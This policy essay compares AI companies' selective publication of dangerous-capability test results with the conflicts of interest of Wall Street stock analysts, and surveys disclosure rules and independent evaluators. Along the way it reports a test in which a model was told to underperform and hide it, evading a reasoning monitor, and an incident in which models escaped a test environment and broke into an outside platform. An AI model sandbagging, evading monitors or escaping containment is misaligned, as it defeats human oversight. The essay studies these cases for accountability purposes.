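# Selective publication of AI dangerous capability evaluations and lessons from the regulation of stock analysts

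## What danger tests are, who reports them, and why stock analysts are a comparison

A dangerous capability evaluation, or danger test, measures whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems or escaping human control. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release and publish results in a system card, a report that also describes the model's safeguards. The company that sells the model also picks the tests, runs most of them and largely decides what goes into the card. Stock research in the United States once had a similar conflict of interest, because analysts who rated companies worked for banks that wanted those companies' business. In 2002 and 2003, regulators required disclosure of these conflicts and separated research from banking. How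 far that experience can guide rules for AI depends on how similar the two kinds of reporting are.

Danger tests come in several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically. In red-teaming, experts probe the model freely for weaknesses. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models independently, uses all three. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a tiered approach in which automated tests take a few days and a worrying result triggers expert work that can last weeks. The institute warns against making strong claims from the automated tests alone, because they do not mirror how people really use a model.

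### One test, from plan to system card

OpenAI has published enough about its procedure for readers to follow a single test through it. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each area. A model reaches High in biology if it meaningfully helps novices, people with only a basic technical background, create known threats. One way to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, approves the description of how each harm could occur.

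OpenAI's staff reasoned that a novice's main obstacle is a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and seldom write down. With the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, they wrote 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, covering all five stages of making a biological weapon. They kept the questions unpublished so that no model could learn the answers in training. The pass mark is 80%, the score a person would get by giving the most common expert answer to every question.

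The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out everything the model can do. The framework calls for the most capable settings and the best available scaffolding (software around the model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps). Because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, it also calls for a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Pre-mitigation results describe a model before its developer adds such safeguards, and post-mitigation results describe it afterwards. The difference can be large enough that a developer offers one model as two products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and gave a few trusted partners the same model with those safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5.

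A model's test score can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63.33% on the tacit-knowledge test, or 38 right answers out of 60. But Astra had declined many questions or answered them only in part, so OpenAI also reports a score that counts every such response as a success, which is 90.00%, or 54 out of 60. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out when it scores its own tests. That method would give about 38 out of 44 here, or 86%. The same answers therefore fall below the pass mark under the first method and above it under the other two. OpenAI's run also departed from its framework because the version it tested refused questions, although counting refusals as successes errs on the side of overstating the danger.

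The results then go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests for High biological capability, and OpenAI treated it as High. The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members, makes the final decision and may act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing, the evaluations in each area and its reasoning, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. It brings in outside evaluators when it judges that a release warrants them, but nobody outside the company and its board has a vote at any step.

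### Five places where skew can enter

A procedure like this can bias public understanding through the choice of tests, the effort put into them, and the selection, interpretation, and timing of published results.

If a developer doesn't run a test, it has no result to withhold. Fortune reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The company said this was because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) listed manipulation again, this time in a separate document written around legal duties in California and the European Union. Developers also replace individual tests, often for good reasons. OpenAI retired one biology test partly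 because a label in the test environment contained the phrase "single_true", which some versions of the model used to work out how many options were right. It published Astra's score on that test one last time. But a developer could also drop an inconvenient test and call it outdated, and outsiders would need the old score to notice.

The effort a developer puts into a test is harder to see from outside. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case where GPT-4 Turbo first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. With better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A test therefore shows the minimum a model can do, and a low score may reflect a weak model or a tester who made little effort. Results also depend on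 how much text the model is allowed to process. When UK AISI ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it plotted the steps completed against the number of tokens (word fragments) each model had processed, up to 100 million. A developer that stopped at 10 million tokens could report less progress without writing anything false.

A model may also deliberately underperform on a test. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the spoiled answers. The experiment does not show that Astra does this without being told to, but it makes a low score weaker evidence that a model is harmless.

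Selective publication in the strict sense means publishing some results and withholding others depending on what they show. A developer can withhold a whole test or the results for some versions of a model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, that some developers give results only for a model with its safeguards in place, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be if users bypassed them. They also complain that many model cards leave out how the developer ran a test and how the result shaped the developer's judgement.

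A developer can withhold hazardous detail without hiding how dangerous its model is. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used operating-system kernel, the core of the system, and within 12 hours it had a working exploit built on a previously unknown flaw. The card reports the success and the time it took, but omits the product's name and how the exploit works, since other people's machines may still be vulnerable. Omitting the success itself would have changed readers' estimate of the danger. A company could, however, use safety as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders could not easily check. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show the sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the card.

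Even complete results need interpreting, because the thresholds are written in words rather than numbers. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws, without human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". As evidence for Critical, OpenAI had the kernel exploit and a successful attack on a browser. The browser attack first worked, after 29 hours, on a build that turned out to lack some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. But the security firm Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets in its own tests, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* records that the model solved none of the hardest class of challenges. OpenAI chose Critical, but a company more anxious to avoid that label could have cited Irregular's findings and chosen High without changing any scores. Other judgements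 are looser still. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

Timing is the last of the five. The disclosure clause in OpenAI's framework sets no date, so the company could hold an alarming result until launch day, when it is too late for anyone to object. With Astra, however, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on August 7, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level and nearly four weeks before it released the model on September 3.

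### What a developer stands to gain or lose

Reassuring results make release easier. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must have strong safeguards in place before it deploys a model rated High, and during development too if the model is rated Critical. Meeting these obligations takes time and loses customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and expected its extra checks to interrupt some legitimate users. Developers also have a legal reason to prefer reassuring results. If someone used a model in an attack, a published finding that it could help with such attacks would be evidence that the developer had known.

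Alarming results can also help a company commercially, because they show that its model is powerful. OpenAI opened Astra's card by calling it the most capable model it had broadly deployed and, in the next sentence, its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Companies that defend networks want a model that finds unknown flaws, and investors may want a stake in the company that built it. The balance of incentives probably differs by subject. Network defenders are an obvious market for hacking skill, but there is no obvious market for skill at troubleshooting a weapon, even if drug researchers would welcome some of the same laboratory knowledge. So incentives alone do not establish whether published results are biased, or in which direction.

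### Who employs stock analysts, and why a "sell" was expensive

A stock analyst studies companies in one industry, forecasts their earnings and advises investors to buy, hold or sell their shares. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, sorts analysts by employer. Buy-side analysts work for funds that invest money, and their advice stays in-house. Independent analysts work for firms that do not underwrite the shares they cover. Sell-side analysts typically work for full-service broker-dealers, large firms that publish research, trade for clients and do investment banking.

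Investment bankers help companies raise money and advise them on mergers. When a company wants to sell new shares, a bank underwrites the sale, which means it sets the terms, finds buyers, often takes on the risk that there are too few of them, and keeps a percentage of the money raised. On a $200 million sale, a 5% fee would earn the bank $10 million, and the bank may earn more when the company next raises capital or buys a competitor. Investors who read the bank's research pay far less for any single report.

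The company's executives choose the bank, and they care what its analyst writes. A sell rating can offend them and push down the share price just as the company is trying to sell shares. They can switch to a bank with a more enthusiastic analyst. Banks could pass this pressure on to their analysts. According to GAO, investigators alleged that bankers evaluated analysts' performance, that analysts' pay depended partly on what they contributed to banking revenue, and that bankers implicitly promised favourable research to prospective clients. Bankers also influenced whether analysts began or continued to cover a company. GAO adds that a conflict of interest does not by itself make research biased. At one point in the boom, however, analysts at banks and brokers were issuing 35 buy recommendations for every sell.

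AI testing and stock analysis are comparable because in both, the public depends on expert assessments from people whose employer profits from certain results, and the employer can shape those results without anyone stating a falsehood. A banker who steers an analyst away from covering a troubled client has much the same effect as an AI company that leaves a test off its list, and in either business a manager who sets a researcher's pay can influence effort and interpretation. The most obvious weakness of the comparison is that an AI developer reports on its own product, while an analyst reports on another company. Analysts at competing firms could study the same stock from the same public accounts, and a bank that stopped its bankers from setting analysts' pay removed much of the reason to flatter a client. An AI company's testers assess what their employer makes, often using versions of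 the model that outsiders can use only with permission. They are therefore more like a company's own accountants than Wall Street analysts. Separating them from the sales staff would not change that, so a full separation would require an outside evaluator to run the tests, or at least judge the results.

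## The case for requiring developers to publish their results

Disclosure is the less strict of the two remedies that regulators tried on Wall Street. Applied to AI, it would let developers test their own models but require them to publish the results. Its supporters first have to explain why a law is needed, since the largest developers were publishing system cards before any law required it, and economic theory gives reason to think that competition alone could lead developers to publish their results.

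### Why voluntary disclosure might seem enough

Suppose every developer tests its model and gets a safety score between 0 and 100, with higher scores for safer models. Readers know that each developer has a score but not what it is. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but it cannot publish a false one. It wants readers' estimate of its score to be as high as possible.

If all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely and nobody publishes, readers can only assume the average, 50. That assumption makes a developer with a 70 look worse than it is, so it publishes, and so does every other developer above 50. Readers now know that a silent developer scored between 0 and 50, and they lower their estimate to 25. Every developer above 25 then does better by publishing, and the estimate for those still silent falls to 12.5. This continues until every developer that scored better than the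 worst score has published.

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) both showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality gains nothing by hiding it, because buyers treat silence as bad news. Economists call this unravelling. If it held for AI developers, a disclosure law would be redundant.

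The result depends on strong assumptions. Publishing must cost nothing. Readers must trust the published score, treat silence as a bad sign, and know what the company wants them to believe. In cybersecurity, an alarming result can attract customers, so readers may not know whether a developer would rather look safe or powerful, which makes a missing score hard to interpret. A developer may also have a good reason for silence, such as withholding details that would help attackers, so readers cannot safely assume the worst. Readers must also know that the score exists, and this is the assumption that most clearly fails.

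### When readers cannot tell whether a test exists

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye studied companies whose shareholders cannot tell whether the manager has received private information. A manager who has learned nothing cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

The safety scores show how much this changes. Keep them uniform from 0 to 100, but let each developer run the test with probability *p*. Readers know *p*, and whether a developer runs the test has nothing to do with how safe its model is. Write *t* for the cut-off, as a fraction of 100, below which developers hide their scores. A silent developer may never have run the test, which has probability 1 − *p*, and then the best guess at its score is ½. Or it ran the test and scored below *t*, which has probability *pt*, and then the best guess is *t*/2. Readers'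 estimate for a silent developer is the weighted average of the two:

[(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pt* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

A developer that scored exactly *t* must do equally well by publishing and by hiding, so this estimate has to equal *t*. Multiplying out gives

*pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0

and the positive solution is *t* = [√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)] ÷ *p*.

If half of developers run the test, those that do hide every score below about 41. The cut-off falls to about 24 if 90% run it, and to about 9 if 99% do. If all developers run the test, the cut-off is zero, so they publish every score, which is Grossman's and Milgrom's result.

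If 50 of 100 developers test, about 21 of them score below 41 and hide the result, and about 29 publish. Readers assume that each of the 71 silent developers would score 41, which is the correct average for the group. The 21 that are hiding a score average only about 21, but readers cannot distinguish them from the 50 that did not test. If 90 developers test instead, the cut-off falls by almost half, but about 22 still hide their scores. More testing narrows the range of scores that a developer can benefit from hiding, but it also produces more scores, and in this example the two effects roughly cancel.

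Making the existence of tests public works better. Once readers know which developers ran a test, a developer with a bad score can no longer pass for one that didn't run it. In the model, unravelling then starts again among the developers that tested, and the hidden region disappears even though no developer is required to publish its score. Partial knowledge also helps. If readers think there is a 50% chance that a developer ran a test, and finding the test promised in its safety framework raises their estimate to 90%, the developer's cut-off drops from 41 to 24.

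McCaslin and colleagues point to the social sciences, where researchers can pre-register a study by filing their plan before they see any data. A developer could similarly file a list of its danger tests before running them, and the name of a test would rarely help an attacker. But any rule that exposes results may discourage testing unless the law also requires the tests, because an untested model that readers assume would score 50 looks better than a tested one that scored 30.

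Developers testing for dangerous capabilities probably have more room to hide bad results than this theoretical model allows. A developer runs many tests on several versions of an AI model, and one that publishes ten good results looks open even if it ran fifteen tests.

### What a useful report would contain

The theory also assumes that a published score has a clear meaning, but GPT-6 Astra's biology result falls above or below the pass mark depending on how one counts refusals. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a reporting standard meant to clarify what scores mean, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology, though its designers think that extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly simple.

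The criteria start with relevance. A developer should explain which dangerous ability the test measures and how that ability could lead to harm, give a sample question with the model's response, and state what result would rule the ability in or out. It should then report the number and type of questions, how it scored them, and how it drew up the grading criteria and checked their quality. If people graded the answers, the developer should describe who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If another AI model graded them, the developer should identify it and say whether anyone compared its marks with those of human or other automated graders.

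Details like these can change what a score means. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it rewrote a published multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols as open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a reader who missed it would have compared o3's score with results from an easier version.

On elicitation, STREAM calls for the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active during the test, and enough detail about the techniques testers used to draw out the model's ability. On performance, it calls for an average or maximum score with its uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other test conditions. To put the score in context, the developer should also report how well people did on the same test, who they were, and how it recruited them. If a human comparison would not work, the developer should explain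 why and offer another comparison.

The last group of criteria is the most ambitious, because it covers judgement. A developer should connect its overall conclusion about risk to the evidence, and say what findings would have proved that conclusion wrong and whether it committed to those conditions beforehand. It should predict how models will perform in the near future. It should also disclose how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them. McCaslin and colleagues ask about time because testing teams often work under intense commercial pressure, which makes mistakes more likely.

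If developers followed all of this, outsiders could judge a published result far better than they can now, but they still could not tell whether other results had been left out. STREAM grades the reporting of tests that appear in a report, and none of its criteria calls for a list of every test the developer ran. A company could get full marks for how it reported six tests and leave out a seventh. Supporters of disclosure therefore need a rule that reports be complete, as well as a standard for how each test is reported.

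### Results before and after safeguards

To address one kind of incompleteness, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test every frontier model twice, once in a version that refuses nothing and once with its safeguards in place. Bowen and Dombrowski work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

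Results for the version without safeguards matter because safeguards fail. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Customers who can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) can remove its refusals, as can a thief who copies its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Results for the version with safeguards show only the minimum an attacker can get through the developer's ordinary service, since someone may later find a new jailbreak.

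Knowing both whether a model refuses dangerous requests and whether it has dangerous abilities can support decisions that neither result supports alone. If a model consistently refuses such requests and also lacks the underlying abilities, the developer can probably release it in any form, including as weights that anyone can download. If it refuses but has the abilities, it may be safe behind the company's own interface, but releasing the weights would be reckless. A reader who sees only the refusals cannot tell these cases apart. A model that answers dangerous requests is not ready for release if it has dangerous abilities. If it lacks them, it may still be fit for release, but the developer has learned that its safeguards are too weak for a more capable successor.

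Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had published and found little consistency, even among companies working on the same risks at the same time. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave dangerous capability results only for the version with safeguards, while its cloud service let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models without restrictions on the data. Meta summed up its chemical, biological and nuclear testing of Llama 3.1 in one sentence and did not say which version it had tested. OpenAI compared both versions of o1 in detail. All of these models are now long out of date.

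Testing a model without refusals is difficult in practice. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same process, so there may be no earlier version without refusals, and the developer has to build one for the test. Companies have also described these versions loosely. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" model without saying how often it refused, and a model that Meta described as having no guardrails still refused requests. Bowen and colleagues want a common definition under which the test version complies with every request it is able to fulfil.

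They would, however, accept a public report that says only whether the model crossed each threshold, while requiring developers to give approved government bodies the results from both versions. That addresses most of the worry about helping attackers, but the public would then depend on officials to notice when a reassuring statement did not match the results.

### What the law requires in December 2026

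Three American states and the European Union have now turned some of this into law. California went first. In June 2025 a state working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out a "trust but verify" approach. Three months later Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. In its findings, the legislature accepted that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

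SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts the heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under that framework, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They can include these summaries in a system card.

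The law does not specify any tests, nor does it require developers to publish all their results. It requires only summaries of assessments made under the developer's own framework, and it does not define how full a summary must be. The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. It covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. On a literal reading, a developer could leave out a test of how much its model helps a human hacker.

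Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This improves on a voluntary system card, because a reader who sees a labelled gap knows that something is missing. But the duty to label covers only what a developer cuts from a document, not a test that the developer never mentioned.

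Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The ban on misleading statements may be the most useful provision against selective publication. A company that publishes five reassuring results and suppresses an alarming sixth has arguably misled its readers, even if all five are accurate. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the attorney general would first have to learn about the sixth result. The law makes that more likely by forbidding developers to retaliate against risk-assessment staff who report a violation.

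If a developer uses a model only inside the company, the public may see nothing. The developer sends summaries of its risk assessments for that use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

Much of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches California's SB 53 word for word, including the duty to publish summaries and the right to redact. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. That version repealed the previous year's text. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject in its framework, whereas New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, a difference that could matter a good deal.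 New York also allows a penalty of up to $3 million for each violation after the first.

In July, the Illinois General Assembly followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It also requires only summaries, but they must be machine-readable, which would make it easier for outsiders to compare many models at once. Its redaction rules match California's and its penalties match New York's. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the annual independent audit as the act's main advance on the other two states' laws, and the auditor will see the unredacted documents. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but some duties, including the audit, start a year later. The duty to publish a framework also starts then. As of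 December 2026, California's is the only one of the three laws in force.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code does not prescribe particular tests. The duty to assess manipulation probably explains why OpenAI began listing it again in 2026.

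A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report that includes all the test results relevant to these risks and explains how it ran the tests. The report must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from a model whose abilities testers have fully drawn out, which is close to what Bowen and colleagues propose. Only national security law can justify redactions in the AI Office's copy. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary can leave out sensitive material. The Code itself has no fines, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the underlying Act.

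| | Fixes the tests? | Requires all results? | Permits redaction? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | No | No, summaries of assessments under the developer's framework | Yes, with reasons | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, but the framework must go into detail | No, summaries as in California | Yes, with reasons | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
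| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027, some duties from 2028) | No | No, machine-readable summaries | Yes, with reasons; the auditor sees the full text | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU Code of Practice (in force for signatories) | No, but it names four risks | Yes to the AI Office, no to the public | Yes in public; hardly at all to the AI Office | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

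The American penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with revenue just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

### Whether developers can choose what they must disclose

Under the state laws, a developer that writes its own framework decides much of what it has to publish. It can promise a few tests, describe them loosely, and still comply in full. The penalties encourage vague promises, because a state can fine a company for breaking a specific promise, which critics allege OpenAI has done, but would struggle to show that a company had broken a vague one.

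No one routinely checks compliance in California either. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover a breach. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

The best defence of SB 53's design is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and elsewhere. It argues that policymakers face a dilemma over evidence. If they fix detailed rules now, they may lock in bad ones because AI changes so quickly, but if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later rules will need. It lets companies design their own risk practices, because they hold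 much of the technical expertise, and gives government a role in verifying their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, likewise calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

This is a good argument against having a legislature write the tests. Several of the tests in Astra's system card would have looked odd in a statute from 2023, and if the law had required OpenAI's flawed biology test, the company would have had to wait for lawmakers to act before retiring it. A law that lets developers write their own frameworks also gives the public more than it would have without a law. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it cannot drop a promised test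 without telling the public.

That protection works only if the old version named the test. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law, and judging by Dye's model, this choice matters a great deal. If a framework names each test, the model versions that will take it and the date by which the company will report, readers know that a result should exist and can treat its absence as bad news. If the framework says only that the company will conduct appropriate evaluations, readers can't tell what a missing result means. New York's demand for detail could push developers towards the first kind of framework if the state enforces it.

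The objection therefore applies to the current state laws, but not to disclosure requirements in general. A law could let developers choose their tests but require them to list each one before running it, report every result, and explain why they abandoned any test on the list. This would cost little compared with the testing itself. No American state requires it yet, but some developers may support stronger rules. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

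Even a complete list would not show weak elicitation, since a company could register a test, put little effort into it and publish the low score on time. STREAM's criteria on elicitation would help an expert spot this, but only if the company described its efforts accurately and in enough detail. Few readers could repeat the test to check that description.

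## The case for separating evaluators from commercial interests

A reader who cannot repeat a danger test has to trust whoever ran it and wrote it up. Supporters of separation therefore think even a complete disclosure rule is too weak. A developer that must publish every result still decides how hard its testers push the model, which people to compare it with, how to count a refusal and when to stop. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, on the usual practice: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

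Commercial interests can distort evaluations without anyone lying. Suppose a model scores 76% on a test with an 80% threshold, three weeks before launch. The testers can report that score, or they can spend the three weeks building better scaffolding, which might push the score past the threshold and delay the launch. Either report would be accurate, but testers are more likely to stop at 76% if their manager wants the launch to go ahead and their bonuses depend on it. Separation would give the decision to people who lose nothing if the launch is late, whereas a disclosure rule would leave it with the same testers.

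### Separation inside a company

A developer could partly separate its own testers from its commercial interests. They would report to a board committee or someone else who is not responsible for the launch, and their pay would not depend on sales or release dates. Product managers could not edit the testers' report, and the testers would have the right to publish it. US regulators put similar barriers between stock analysts and investment bankers in 2002 and 2003.

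OpenAI and Anthropic have parts of such a system. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which the chief executive can overrule. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee responsible for safety. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), warns that an employee in such a post may have reasons to play down difficult findings, or may lack the authority to push through expensive changes. Having a review group or a safety officer also doesn't determine what testers' bonuses depend on or whether testers may publish over a manager's objection. California's SB 53 protects risk-assessment staff who report a violation, but this protection is much narrower than a right to publish.

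Even with these measures, a company's own staff would still be insiders, and any who own its shares would gain from a successful launch no matter who set their bonuses. Most current proposals therefore focus on outside evaluators.

### Embedded assessments

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked through an interface that let them send prompts to a model and read its answers. In an embedded assessment, they usually work in the developer's offices and get employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. This could expose skew that is not visible in a published report. An evaluator who can read the developer's test transcripts and elicitation logs can see whether its testers made a serious effort. Charnock and colleagues point out that talking to staff also makes evaluators more confident that the company is not withholding something important, because they can compare the official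 account with what employees say.

Only a few such assessments have taken place. In March 2026, one employee of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic examining how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated an incident at OpenAI. The company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators had planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six with OpenAI's agreement. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

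In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators permanently, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because OpenAI offers only "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Before signing, Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

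### The terms that decide independence

An evaluator's independence depends largely on its contract with the developer. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what such a contract should contain. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, a network of outside evaluators, so the letter comes partly from organisations that want this work.

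Its financial conditions are that no AI company should own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the findings. The nonprofit SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments but not others, and discloses which arrangement applied in every public report. With a fixed fee, an evaluator can't earn more from an assessment by reporting favorable findings, but it may still want the next contract. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the initial money, so someone else would need to choose the evaluators.

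A developer's competitors can also have an interest in the result. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will publish some findings from its work at OpenAI, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over the company, but AEF-1, the forum's detailed standard from December 2025, would not expressly forbid it. The standard rules out control by the developer under assessment, but only requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake.

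An evaluator may also hope to work for the company later. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and auditors face cooling-off periods, which stop them from moving straight to an organisation they have just inspected. Charnock and colleagues suggest the same for AI evaluators, along with rotating staff between reviews. But they put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts, because few people have the skills and a ban on future jobs would make recruitment harder.

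The quality of the disclosure rules therefore matters, and AEF-1's question about employment covers only evaluators who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the assessment. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosures for a recent assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same truthful answer without mentioning them.

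The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive customer data. Charnock and colleagues also want the company to grant requests for further access by default and explain any refusal to the evaluator.

The forum also wants evaluators to keep full editorial control, except that the company would have a limited time to remove material to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, follows this in part. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a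 statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This condition prevents an offhand, mistaken remark from becoming a published finding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo can report from its staff, and access to what staff say is one of the main benefits of working on site.

Finally, a contract can specify what happens when an evaluator finds something serious and the developer does nothing. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the findings go to a named senior employee and then, if the problem remains, to the board or another oversight body. They would later add a government body as a last resort. METR's public account of its work at Anthropic describes no such procedure, although Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings and fixed one flaw within 24 hours.

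### What four companies could block in METR's report

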